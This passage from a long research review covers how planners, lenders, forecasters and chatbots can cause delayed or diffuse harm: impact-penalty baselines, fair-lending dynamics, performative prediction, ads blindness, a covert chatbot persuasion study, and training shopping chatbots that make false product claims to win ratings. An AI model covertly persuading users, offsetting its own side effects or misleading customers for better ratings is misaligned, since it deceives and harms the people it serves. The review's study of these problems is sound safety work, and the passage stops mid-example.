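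Reconstruction gives much less reason to keep social facts. A camera can show oil on a square, but not that a beaver needs to cross it. Vakalis also tested whether models would learn a number that no single frame revealed but that could be worked out from the sequence of frames. None of the five models trained only to predict what came next held the number in a recoverable form, and knowing it would have cut their prediction error by only about 0.3 percent. The same kind of model did learn the number when trained to predict it directly. This was an exploratory result in one artificial environment, but riders' growing reluctance to take a slow bus seems similar. It appears only in patterns over many days, and a driving model could predict the next second of traffic almost as well without it.

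Much recent work tries to make models leave out more. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) removes image reconstruction from a Dreamer-type model so that it doesn't have to keep irrelevant visual detail. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a written description of the task to decide what the state should preserve and suppress. These are sensible ways to improve planning, but they conflict with Klassen and colleagues' request that models learn more effects than one objective needs. The written description might also be useful for safety if it listed oil and animals among the things to preserve.

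A planner's model can keep more information without making the planner worse. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that redraws the game from the hidden state. This version played slightly better at two board games and had mixed results on Atari. But Jinke He and colleagues found in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that MuZero's model is less reliable for policies it was not trained on, so a reviewer who uses the redrawn pictures to preview an unusual alternative, such as stopping to clean the road, may get a poor forecast.

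### The open door

A planner can mishandle a delayed harm even when its model has every variable it needs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that is in a house and has to go to the store. There is a vase in the house, and it is windy outside.

1. The agent opens the door and steps out. The vase is intact.
2. If the agent does nothing more about the door, the wind blows in and knocks over the vase. The agent arrives at the store with the vase broken.
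3. If it closes the door before leaving, it arrives with the vase intact.

The reward is only for reaching the store, so the agent needs a separate reason to close the door. A common approach is an impact penalty, which subtracts β·d(s, b) from the reward. Here s is the actual state, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The obvious baseline is the state at the start, but then the agent is penalised for changes that other people make. In a test world with a sushi conveyor belt, it has a reason to take away a dish that a customer is about to eat. Researchers therefore usually compare the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. There are two ways to do this:

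- The **initial baseline** is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The **stepwise baseline** is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm when used alone. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the planner runs its world model forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compares the two futures.

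In the story, the vase will break if the agent opens the door but not if it stays put, so the agent receives a penalty for the difference, say 1. The next comparison starts with the door already open. From there, the vase will break whether the agent goes to the store or does nothing, so there is no further penalty.

| The agent's plan | Penalty for the vase, stepwise with rollouts | Penalty for the vase, initial baseline |
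|---|---|---|
| Open the door, leave it open, go to the store | 1 | 1 |
| Open the door, close it, go to the store | 1 | 0 |

The stepwise method does predict the harm and penalise it. But it applies the penalty when the door opens, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce it. Closing the door takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open. Some measures of difference make the incentive even worse. Attainable utility, a widely used measure, penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, even an improvement. Saving a vase that would otherwise break is such a change, so it can bring a second penalty.

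The initial baseline gets this case right because it always compares the result with the untouched house. It fails when the agent's task is to prevent something. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties, which is called offsetting.

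The 2018 paper recommended the stepwise baseline because it avoids offsetting. Two years later, largely the same researchers recommended the initial baseline because of the open-door problem. Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own action. Krakovna and colleagues argue that undoing an effect is bad when the effect was the point of the task and good when it was incidental. They suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of once for picking it up. That seems right for vases, but it requires someone to specify the purpose of the task correctly.

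### How far ahead to look

An inaction rollout has to be long enough to reach the harm. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this field, lists the choice of time window as an open problem. One early method compared the two futures at a single later moment and so missed anything that happened after it. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues avoids a fixed cut-off by adding up the differences at all future steps, with the difference k steps ahead weighted by γᵏ. But a permanent harm that begins after n steps then counts only γⁿ times as much as one that begins immediately. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 500 steps reduces the weight to less than 1 percent. Raising γ gives late harms more weight, but the total then depends more on the later steps of the rollout, where a learned model is least accurate.

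Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares the result with doing nothing for that whole window. The agent would then have a reason to close the door if the vase would otherwise break within the window. It would still miss any harm after the window. They think offsetting is mostly acceptable over short periods and more dangerous over long ones, because other people may have made decisions based on the change. For example, if shops have closed because of a delivery service, withdrawing the vans years later would not bring the shops back, and would hurt the customers who now depend on deliveries.

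"Doing nothing" is not always harmless either. The review points out that a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. The baseline may also be impossible to compute when it includes people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. A fair comparison requires knowing what this visitor would have done on this occasion, and they say it is unclear how to find that out except in a simulator that can replay the same random events.

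A planner with a longer window still needs a way to count small effects on many people. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to track billions of coarse features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list could include social quantities, but one of their example formulas measures impact by the largest change in any single feature. If each bus rider's delay were a feature, that formula would count 20,000 riders losing a minute each the same as one rider losing a minute, while adding up the changes would give the 20,000 delays a higher total.

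### Beyond the toy worlds

These are early formal results. The door story has six states, and the experiments are not much bigger. Krakovna and colleagues tested a method that rewards an agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable, using the initial baseline. An exact version avoided every side effect in three small grid worlds, but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation handled that puzzle with about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without the reward. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects that impact measures work mainly in simple grid worlds, because they need states the agent can observe, whereas advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe.

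Some later methods relax the original assumptions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility so that almost any scoring function can measure impact. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The baseline problem has been harder to fix. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) has agents imagine how their actions affect others, but it still uses the stepwise baseline, so the open door remains a relevant test.

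*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents when evaluating a finished agent. An exception is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), whose setting resembles the wildlife domain with work teams in place of animals. Agents ask one another for favours, some of which are traps that can damage an absent team's work. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. This was partly because agents helped less. They granted 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

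The same study tested an automatic check that showed agents the errors their earlier edits had caused elsewhere. This appeared to let them keep granting favours in safer ways. The check needs no forecast, but it can report only damage that has already happened and that a software test can detect.

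## Lending: an economic harm that appears after the decision

A loan can harm the borrower. If they default months later, their credit score drops and the next loan becomes harder to get. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modeled this later effect when most research on fair algorithms looked only at the decision itself.

### One loan and one later score

The model covers a single round of lending. Everyone has a credit score x, and people with that score repay with probability ρ(x). In the experiment that Liu and colleagues ran, repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. The expected change for one borrower is therefore

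Δ(x) = 75·ρ(x) − 150·(1 − ρ(x))

To get the result for a group, let π(x) be the share of the group with score x, and let τ(x) be the probability that the lender approves someone with that score. The expected change in the group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x)·τ(x)·Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores. A positive Δμ is an improvement, zero is stagnation and a negative Δμ is a decline, which the paper also calls "active harm".

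This is a very small world model. Its state is the distribution of scores in each group, and its action is a rule for a whole population, unlike the actions in the delivery van's model.

An applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying has an expected change of 0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15 points. This is an average; out of ten such borrowers, about six gain 75 points and four lose 150. The expected change is zero at a two-thirds chance of repaying.

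The lender breaks even at a different probability of repayment. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even probability is 80 percent. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, it is about 91 percent. The table uses the four-to-one ratio and counts the profit on a repaid loan as 1.

| Chance of repaying | Borrower's average change in score | Lender's average profit |
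|---|---|---|
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |

A lender interested only in profit rejects everyone with less than an 80 percent chance of repaying, so it makes no loan that lowers the borrower's expected score. It also rejects people with a 67 to 80 percent chance, whose scores would rise on average. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever the lender's break-even repayment probability is higher than the borrower's, maximising profit cannot lower the average score.

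### How a rule meant to help can lower scores

Two common fairness rules change who gets loans. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

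For example, suppose 20 percent of group A have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 percent have a 70 percent chance, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. In group B, 90 percent have a 95 percent chance and the rest have a 50 percent chance. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 20 percent of A and 90 percent of B.

Under demographic parity, the lender must approve the same share of each group. Suppose A makes up 18 percent of the population. Once half of each group has loans, approving an equal further share of each loses 1.5 per loan in A and earns 0.75 per loan in B. Weighted by group size, the loss is 0.27 and the gain 0.62, so the lender keeps going until it has approved 90 percent of each group. If the groups are the same size, the loss is 0.75 and the gain 0.38, so it stops at 50 percent.

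| Lending rule | Share of A approved | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 20% | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity, groups of equal size | 50% | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity, A is 18% of the population | 90% | −2.25 |

So the same rule helps A when A is large but harms it when A is small, because bad loans to a small group cost the lender much less than giving up good loans to B.

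### The 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. They compared Black borrowers (18 percent) with non-Hispanic white borrowers (82 percent). They calculated a repayment rate for each score in each group from records of who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months.

When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group, while equal opportunity and pure profit-seeking raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three rules lowered the group's average score.

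The scores and repayment rates in this experiment are real, but the 75- and 150-point score changes and the lender's costs are assumptions. Nobody followed these borrowers to see how a different lending rule changed their scores. The result shows that the harm is possible with a realistic population, but not that any bank's fairness policy has caused it.

The paper also gives a reason to think the harm may be less common than the example suggests. If a lender underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, it lends too little at first, so a rule that pushes it to lend more can increase lending further before doing damage. The paper suggests dropping the indirect rules and choosing the policy that raises the group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. This is a sensible use of a forecast, but it depends entirely on estimating Δ(x) accurately.

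### After many loans

The model stops after one round and assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated a similar lending problem over many rounds, so that each repayment or default changed the scores the lender saw next. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) reports that the equal-opportunity lender sometimes set a lower approval threshold for the disadvantaged group. That group's scores fell further, and the gap between the groups grew wider than under a profit-seeking lender. But the group also received many more loans, so whether the rule harmed it depends on whether you care more about credit scores or access to credit.

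The same work found that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it overall. Suppose the lender approves 50 percent of creditworthy applicants in both groups one year and 90 percent in both groups the next. A group with 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second has an approval rate of 80 percent over the two years. A group with 300 and then 100 has a rate of 60 percent. A reviewer who checked each year's preview separately would not see this gap.

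In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), the lender's decisions affect who applies. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or if the lender has recently approved others in it. The lender takes this response into account when learning its policy.

| What the lender pursues | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
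|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The equal-opportunity lender met its target early. After that, the target no longer affected its decisions, and the lender behaved much like the one that pursued only profit. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in each period peaked at around 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent. The equal-opportunity measure compares only people who apply, so it leaves out women who have given up applying.

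Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal outcomes, but in their simulator a default leaves the borrower no poorer. The lender can approve nearly everyone without hurting them, so the harm Liu and colleagues found in 2018 cannot occur. If defaults did cost borrowers money, a lender aiming for equal wealth might still do well, because it would take those losses into account, but their simulations don't test this.

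Other recent simulations add further complications:

- Real lenders never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), fairness methods that ignored this did little better for the whole population than an ordinary learner. A method that corrected for it was as fair as one that could see everyone's true outcome.
- In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, rejected applicants can leave for good, so two groups may look more equal only because the people who fared worst have gone.
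- *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that a very small advantage for one group can produce a lasting gap, and that groups which have reached parity can drift apart again.

None of these effects appears after a single round. But adding rounds also adds assumptions, and the simulators often borrow them from one another. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for this kind of analysis, took its lending dynamics from earlier studies and compared its results with earlier analyses instead of real-world outcomes. When two such simulations agree, they may simply share an assumption. (Forecasting real economic change over years is harder still.)

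### When the forecast changes the borrower

Like a lender's decision, a forecast can change the borrower if someone acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such forecasts performative, and a survey, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), treats the delayed impact of lending rules as one case of performativity.

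Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model. If D(θ) is the population that results from using model θ, the relevant error is θ's average error on D(θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call performative risk. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A **stable** model has the smallest error of any model on the population that it has itself produced. Retraining it on new data changes nothing.
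- An **optimal** model has the lowest performative risk. The comparison is with the populations that other models would have produced.

We can adapt a coin-flip example from the paper to lending. Suppose a bank forecasts an applicant's default probability as p, then sets an interest rate that makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2p. If the bank forecasts 70 percent, 74 percent of these applicants will default. If it retrains on that result and forecasts 74 percent, 74.8 percent will default. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 75 percent, where it matches the actual default rate.

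| Bank's forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.600 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven points, but it gets the best prediction score because it causes more defaults, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The forecast that causes the fewest defaults gets by far the worst score, so a borrower would rank the rows in the opposite order.

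Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the model's predictions and the measure of error is well behaved. Otherwise, the model can go back and forth forever, as a traffic forecast would if every driver avoided a road when a jam was forecast and crowded onto it when the forecast was clear.

Methods that look for a stable model can also settle on a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which they end up with the highest possible performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it.

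### What to show the reviewer

A good record is weak evidence of a forecaster's quality when its forecasts can influence the outcomes. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people could react in ways that made the forecasts false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that match the outcomes, however people respond. He also shows that such a forecast can have an error at least as large as any alternative would have had. Someone who looked only at the record might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

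A reviewer at the bank who saw "75 percent chance of default" would have an accurate number, but would not see which interest rate it assumes or that a lower rate would reduce the risk. The bank should show the predicted default rate at each interest rate it could charge, and the result of refusing the loan.

That table may be difficult to fill in. If the bank has always charged risky applicants a high rate, its records contain no risky applicants with a low rate. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) distinguishes stability, which concerns the data a forecast has produced, from optimality, which concerns the data other forecasts would have produced. The bank would need to vary its rates or use data from a lender that has.

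The problem is worse when people can read a forecast of their own behavior. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. In the example, publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent makes the probability of a run match the forecast. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are equally honest and get the same squared-error score, although almost everyone would prefer a 10 percent chance of a run.

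Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that scoring rules designed to reward honesty can fail to do so when forecasts influence the outcome, as with the 83.3 percent forecast above. In their simulations, the forecasts with the best expected scores were often off by more than 5 to 10 percent. Some other training methods lead to forecasts that come true, or nearly so, but accuracy alone doesn't favour a forecast of 10 percent over one of 90 percent.

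Publishing a forecast therefore needs its own preview. Whoever decides whether to publish should see every forecast that would come true if the newspaper published it, what would follow from each, and what would probably happen if the newspaper published nothing. The problem is much smaller if only the reviewer sees the preview. The forecast can then affect the world only through the reviewer's decision, and the preview can show the result of each decision separately.

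### Why this harm could go into a model

Lending was a favourable case for modelling delayed harm because people already knew that a default could hurt the borrower, and credit agencies already kept a score that fell when it happened. Liu and colleagues only had to choose that score as their variable and specify how far it moves. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) point out that the studies by Liu and by D'Amour assume a known link between a decision and its later effect. Their own algorithm does not need to be given that link, and it limits the chance of returning a policy that is unfair in the long run. It still needs someone to decide which later effect counts, and enough data about it.

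The 2018 model leaves out harms that nobody has named. If someone skips meals for a year to keep up their payments and repays the loan, the model adds 75 points to their score and counts them as better off.

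## Effects of repeated exposure: search advertising and chatbot persuasion

One extra advertisement on a search page takes perhaps a second of a user's attention. After a few hundred, the user may have learned to skip advertisements altogether. No single page view shows that learning, and nobody keeps a record of advertising's effects on people comparable to a credit score. Google measured the learning in experiments that lasted months, then used the results to forecast the effects of new changes.

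### Measuring what users have learned

Companies usually try out a change to a website with an A/B test, which shows the current version, A, to one random group of users and a new version, B, to another. Most of these tests last two weeks or less. If B has more advertisements, a short test will tend to favour it, because more advertisements bring in more clicks and money at first. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) argue in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that it is misguided to think more advertisements mean more money in the long run. Users who keep seeing poor advertisements become less willing to click on any of them, an effect called ads blindness, while good advertisements make users more willing to click.

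Running the same test for longer doesn't isolate this effect. The immediate difference between A and B is much larger than the learning, and it drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. A small drift can hide months of learning. The Google team found it basically impossible to correct for the drift with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead:

1. Both groups see version A for a while, to check that they behave alike.
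2. One group stays on A and the other sees B, usually for about three months.
3. Both groups see A again.

In the third step, called the post-period, both groups see the same thing, so any difference in their behavior must come from what they saw before. Suppose both groups clicked on 10 of every 1,000 advertisements at the start. If the group that saw B now clicks on 9.5 and the other group still clicks on 10, three months of B have made people 5 percent less likely to click.

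The drawback is that this method gives no results until the test is over. To track users' learning as it happened, the team drew a new random sample each day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw A, and showed that sample B for one day. They compared each day's sample with the group that had seen B for weeks.

| Comparison | What the groups see today | What they saw before | What a difference measures |
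|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | A and B | A and B | Immediate effect and learning, mixed |
| Post-period | A and A | A and B | Learning, once the test is over |
| One-day group and long-term group | B and B | A and B | Learning, while the test runs |

The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and settled there, roughly along the curve

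L(t) = L∞ · (1 − e^(−rt))

where L(t) is the change after time t, L∞ is the final change and r is the speed of learning. One value of r fitted all ten reasonably well, so a forecast for a similar change mainly has to get L∞ right.

The curve also shows how much a short test can miss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry workshop where participants said that changes to social media rankings can take about a month to reach half of their final effect on daily use. If that effect follows the same kind of curve, it reaches 28 percent of its final size after two weeks and 88 percent after three months.

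### Forecasting the effect of a new change

Google could not run a three-month study for every change, so the team built a model to predict the learning from measures available early on. Each finished study gave them one data point, pairing the early measures with the learning that followed. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the learning depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was. Google can measure both within days, so the model can forecast a change's effect on learning after only a short test.

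Each data point took about three months to collect, so there were very few. A complicated model can fit a handful of points perfectly and still predict badly, so the team kept theirs simple. Several studies had also tested similar changes. Building the model on one study and checking it against a similar one makes the model look more accurate than it is. Changes to the page's design were harder to predict, and the team left them out of the main comparison of forecasts with results.

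In 2011 Google added the long-term effect of showing each advertisement to the formula that decides which ones appear. This change works like the proposed charge on empty robotaxi time. Google also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

Google had a strong reason to look for this effect because ads blindness costs it money. The lost clicks are only indirect evidence of harm to users, who may even be better off ignoring advertisements. The experiments measured clicks, not the time and attention that users lose. Hohnhold and colleagues note that because the experiments randomized users, they also could not show how advertisers or other publishers would respond.

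### The surrogate index

Google's model is a special case of a common approach in economics and medicine, which is to predict a late outcome from early signs, called surrogates. Cancer researchers use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival, for example. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine several surrogates into one forecast. It needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received the action and what the early signs were, but ends before the late outcome. The second is a set of older records that contain the early signs and the late outcome, but not the action. The older records give the surrogate index,

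μ(s, x) = average of Y among people with early signs s and background x

where Y is the late outcome. The forecast effect of the action is the difference in the average index between people in the experiment who received the action and people who did not. In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies the action's effect on each early sign by the weight of that sign in the older records, and adds up the results.

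The main assumption is that the action affects the late outcome only through the early signs, so once we know someone's early signs and background, knowing whether they received the action doesn't help us predict their late outcome. The method also assumes that the experiment makes a fair comparison and that the link between early signs and late outcome is the same in both datasets.

An invented example shows how the main assumption can fail. In a search company's old records, people who click on one more advertisement per week in their first two weeks also click on 0.8 more per week a year later. The company tests a page with extra advertisements, and early clicks rise by 0.5 per week. It therefore forecasts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 more clicks per week a year later. But many of the extra advertisements are poor, and people gradually learn to ignore advertisements, which removes 0.6 clicks per week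 by the end of the year. The true effect is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 clicks per week, so the forecast has the wrong sign.

The company could correct the forecast by adding a second early sign. Suppose the new page lowers the average relevance rating of advertisements by 0.3 points, and each point is worth 2 clicks per week a year later. The forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2, which is correct. But someone has to suspect first that relevance matters. The company can't detect the omission from its two sets of data, because neither contains the action, the early signs and the late outcome together. Athey and colleagues raise the same concern about a real case, in which smaller school classes may increase later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure.

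Hidden common causes are a separate problem. People with a lot of free time click more both in the first two weeks and a year later. If free time explains most of the 0.8, raising someone's early clicks will raise their later clicks much less than we would predict from the records. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could then raise early engagement while lowering the number of people who stay. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop versions of the method for cases with hidden causes.

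### How well early signs work

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme that had nine years of known results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and forecast them from early results there and records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With only six quarters of data, the forecast came close to the programme's nine-year effect on employment. The result is impressive, but the test was favourable, since all four places ran the same programme in the same state and the forecast used early employment to predict later employment.

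Evidence from online platforms is also fairly encouraging. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that forecasts at Netflix agreed with results after two months about 95 percent of the time. But when the forecast favoured launching a change, the two-month result agreed only 79 percent of the time, and the forecasts identified only 65 percent of the changes that had a clear benefit. These figures imply that only about one test in ten had a clear benefit, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90 percent of the time.

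The 26 experts at the workshop Sigerson and colleagues describe largely agreed that a change that helps at first rarely hurts later. Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality controls, including the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

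Even when a short-term estimate has the right direction, its size can be badly wrong. The music service Pandora varied its advertising for 21 months and found that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. When researchers estimated the long-term effects from ordinary usage records instead of the experiment, some estimates had the wrong sign.

These tests score a forecast by how well it predicts measures such as revenue or use. A product that keeps people awake at night could do well on both measures. Asking users whether they are satisfied helps, though their answers may change once they know how things turned out.

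### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Although short tests can miss a slow harm from advertising, they may exaggerate one from persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

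| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A forecast based only on the second row could overestimate the effect of weekly conversations. Adding up 21 points for each of eight conversations gives 168, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A more careful forecaster would allow for fading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. At that rate, a 21-point shift would shrink to about 8 points, which is still far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion achieved.

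Much of the gap may arise because people rarely encounter the argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment that assigns people to a persuasive conversation ensures that they receive the message, but in daily use many people never discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only 5 percent of users had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, and the rest had none, the average shift would be about 1 point. The same average could arise if everyone heard the arguments but covert ones barely worked. A company would need to know which explanation was correct before forecasting the effect of a chatbot that raises politics more often.

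Nobody in the experiment had eight open conversations, so it does not show that open persuasion wears off with repetition. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force people into political conversations. That seems right for typical users but less certain for people who choose to argue about politics with a chatbot every week, whose views might shift much more.

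*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in studies, but finds no evidence of such persuasion outside them. That absence is good evidence against very large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones, because nobody would notice a one-point shift across a country without a comparison group.

A shift of one point could still matter. Among 100 million users, a million people would change their answer, a diffuse effect like the bus riders' lost minutes. In this experiment the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so many of the shifts would cancel out in a divided population, but they would add up if a company or government pushed everyone the same way.

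Effects this small are also hard to measure. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views reduces that number, but a large platform could still run such a study far more easily than a university could.

### What a preview would need

A preview could show a reviewer that a more crowded search page will reduce clicks next year, because Google has already measured how similar pages affected similar users. Simulating one page view in more detail would not reveal this, and neither would multiplying its effect by a year's worth of searches, because the user changes during the year. The forecast has to be based on past long-term measurements of how the same kind of action affected the same kind of people.

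Both conditions are hard to meet. Google's studies of advertising quality are of little use for predicting the effects of a new page design, and results from open political conversations were a poor predictor of covert persuasion. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) adds that earlier work on surrogates mostly concerned the late effects of short treatments. Exposure to a chatbot, unlike a training course, is ongoing, and the chatbot's maker may update it several times a year. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that change over time as an unsolved problem, and conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

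Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" of early signs that have correctly predicted late outcomes across several studies. A preview could use such a library to show, next to each forecast, how many comparable studies it is based on and how long the longest one ran. If an action has no comparable study, the preview should mark the long-term effect as unknown, because a reviewer may read an omission as zero effect.

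The library would still describe one change at a time, but small harms can add up across changes, as they did across the van's stops. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. To measure the combined effect of its changes, a company can keep a random group of users on the old version for a year or more and compare them with everyone else.

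Measuring a suspected harm also requires somebody to be exposed to it. Google's test users saw some poor advertisements for three months. To get equally good data on covert persuasion, a company would have to manipulate some of its own customers for just as long.

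## A shopping adviser: showing evaluators simulated outcomes

A company can study a suspected harm without exposing its customers to it by simulating the harm. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A language model predicted what a customer would buy after hearing the advice and whether the purchase would turn out well. An evaluator saw the prediction before rating the advice, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The prediction is a consequence preview, but the evaluator uses it to rate advice during training, and nobody checks a preview before each real conversation.

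### Rating advice before anyone knows how it turned out

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators compare two answers and pick the better one, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those. This works for a poem, because the evaluator can judge the poem itself. Shopping advice is only good if the customer ends up with a suitable product. An evaluator who rates the advice straight after the conversation has to guess whether that will happen, mostly from what the chatbot said. Advice that raises the evaluator's hopes gets a better rating whether or not those hopes are justified, so training rewards it.

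The paper expresses this with two values. In simplified notation, m is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, a(m) is what they then do, w represents the facts about the products, and U(a, w) is how well that action turns out for the customer.

- The **foresight value** is the average of U(a(m), w) when w comes from the customer's own beliefs, which depend on m.
- The **hindsight value** is the average of U(a(m), w) when w comes from the world model's beliefs, which do not depend on m.

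The advice affects the foresight value by changing what the customer does and what they expect. It affects the hindsight value only by changing what they do.

In one of the paper's test cases, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. Suppose a suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1, an unsuitable purchase is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that a false claim makes the customer 95 percent sure that a television has 8K, while the world model assigns this a probability of 10 percent.

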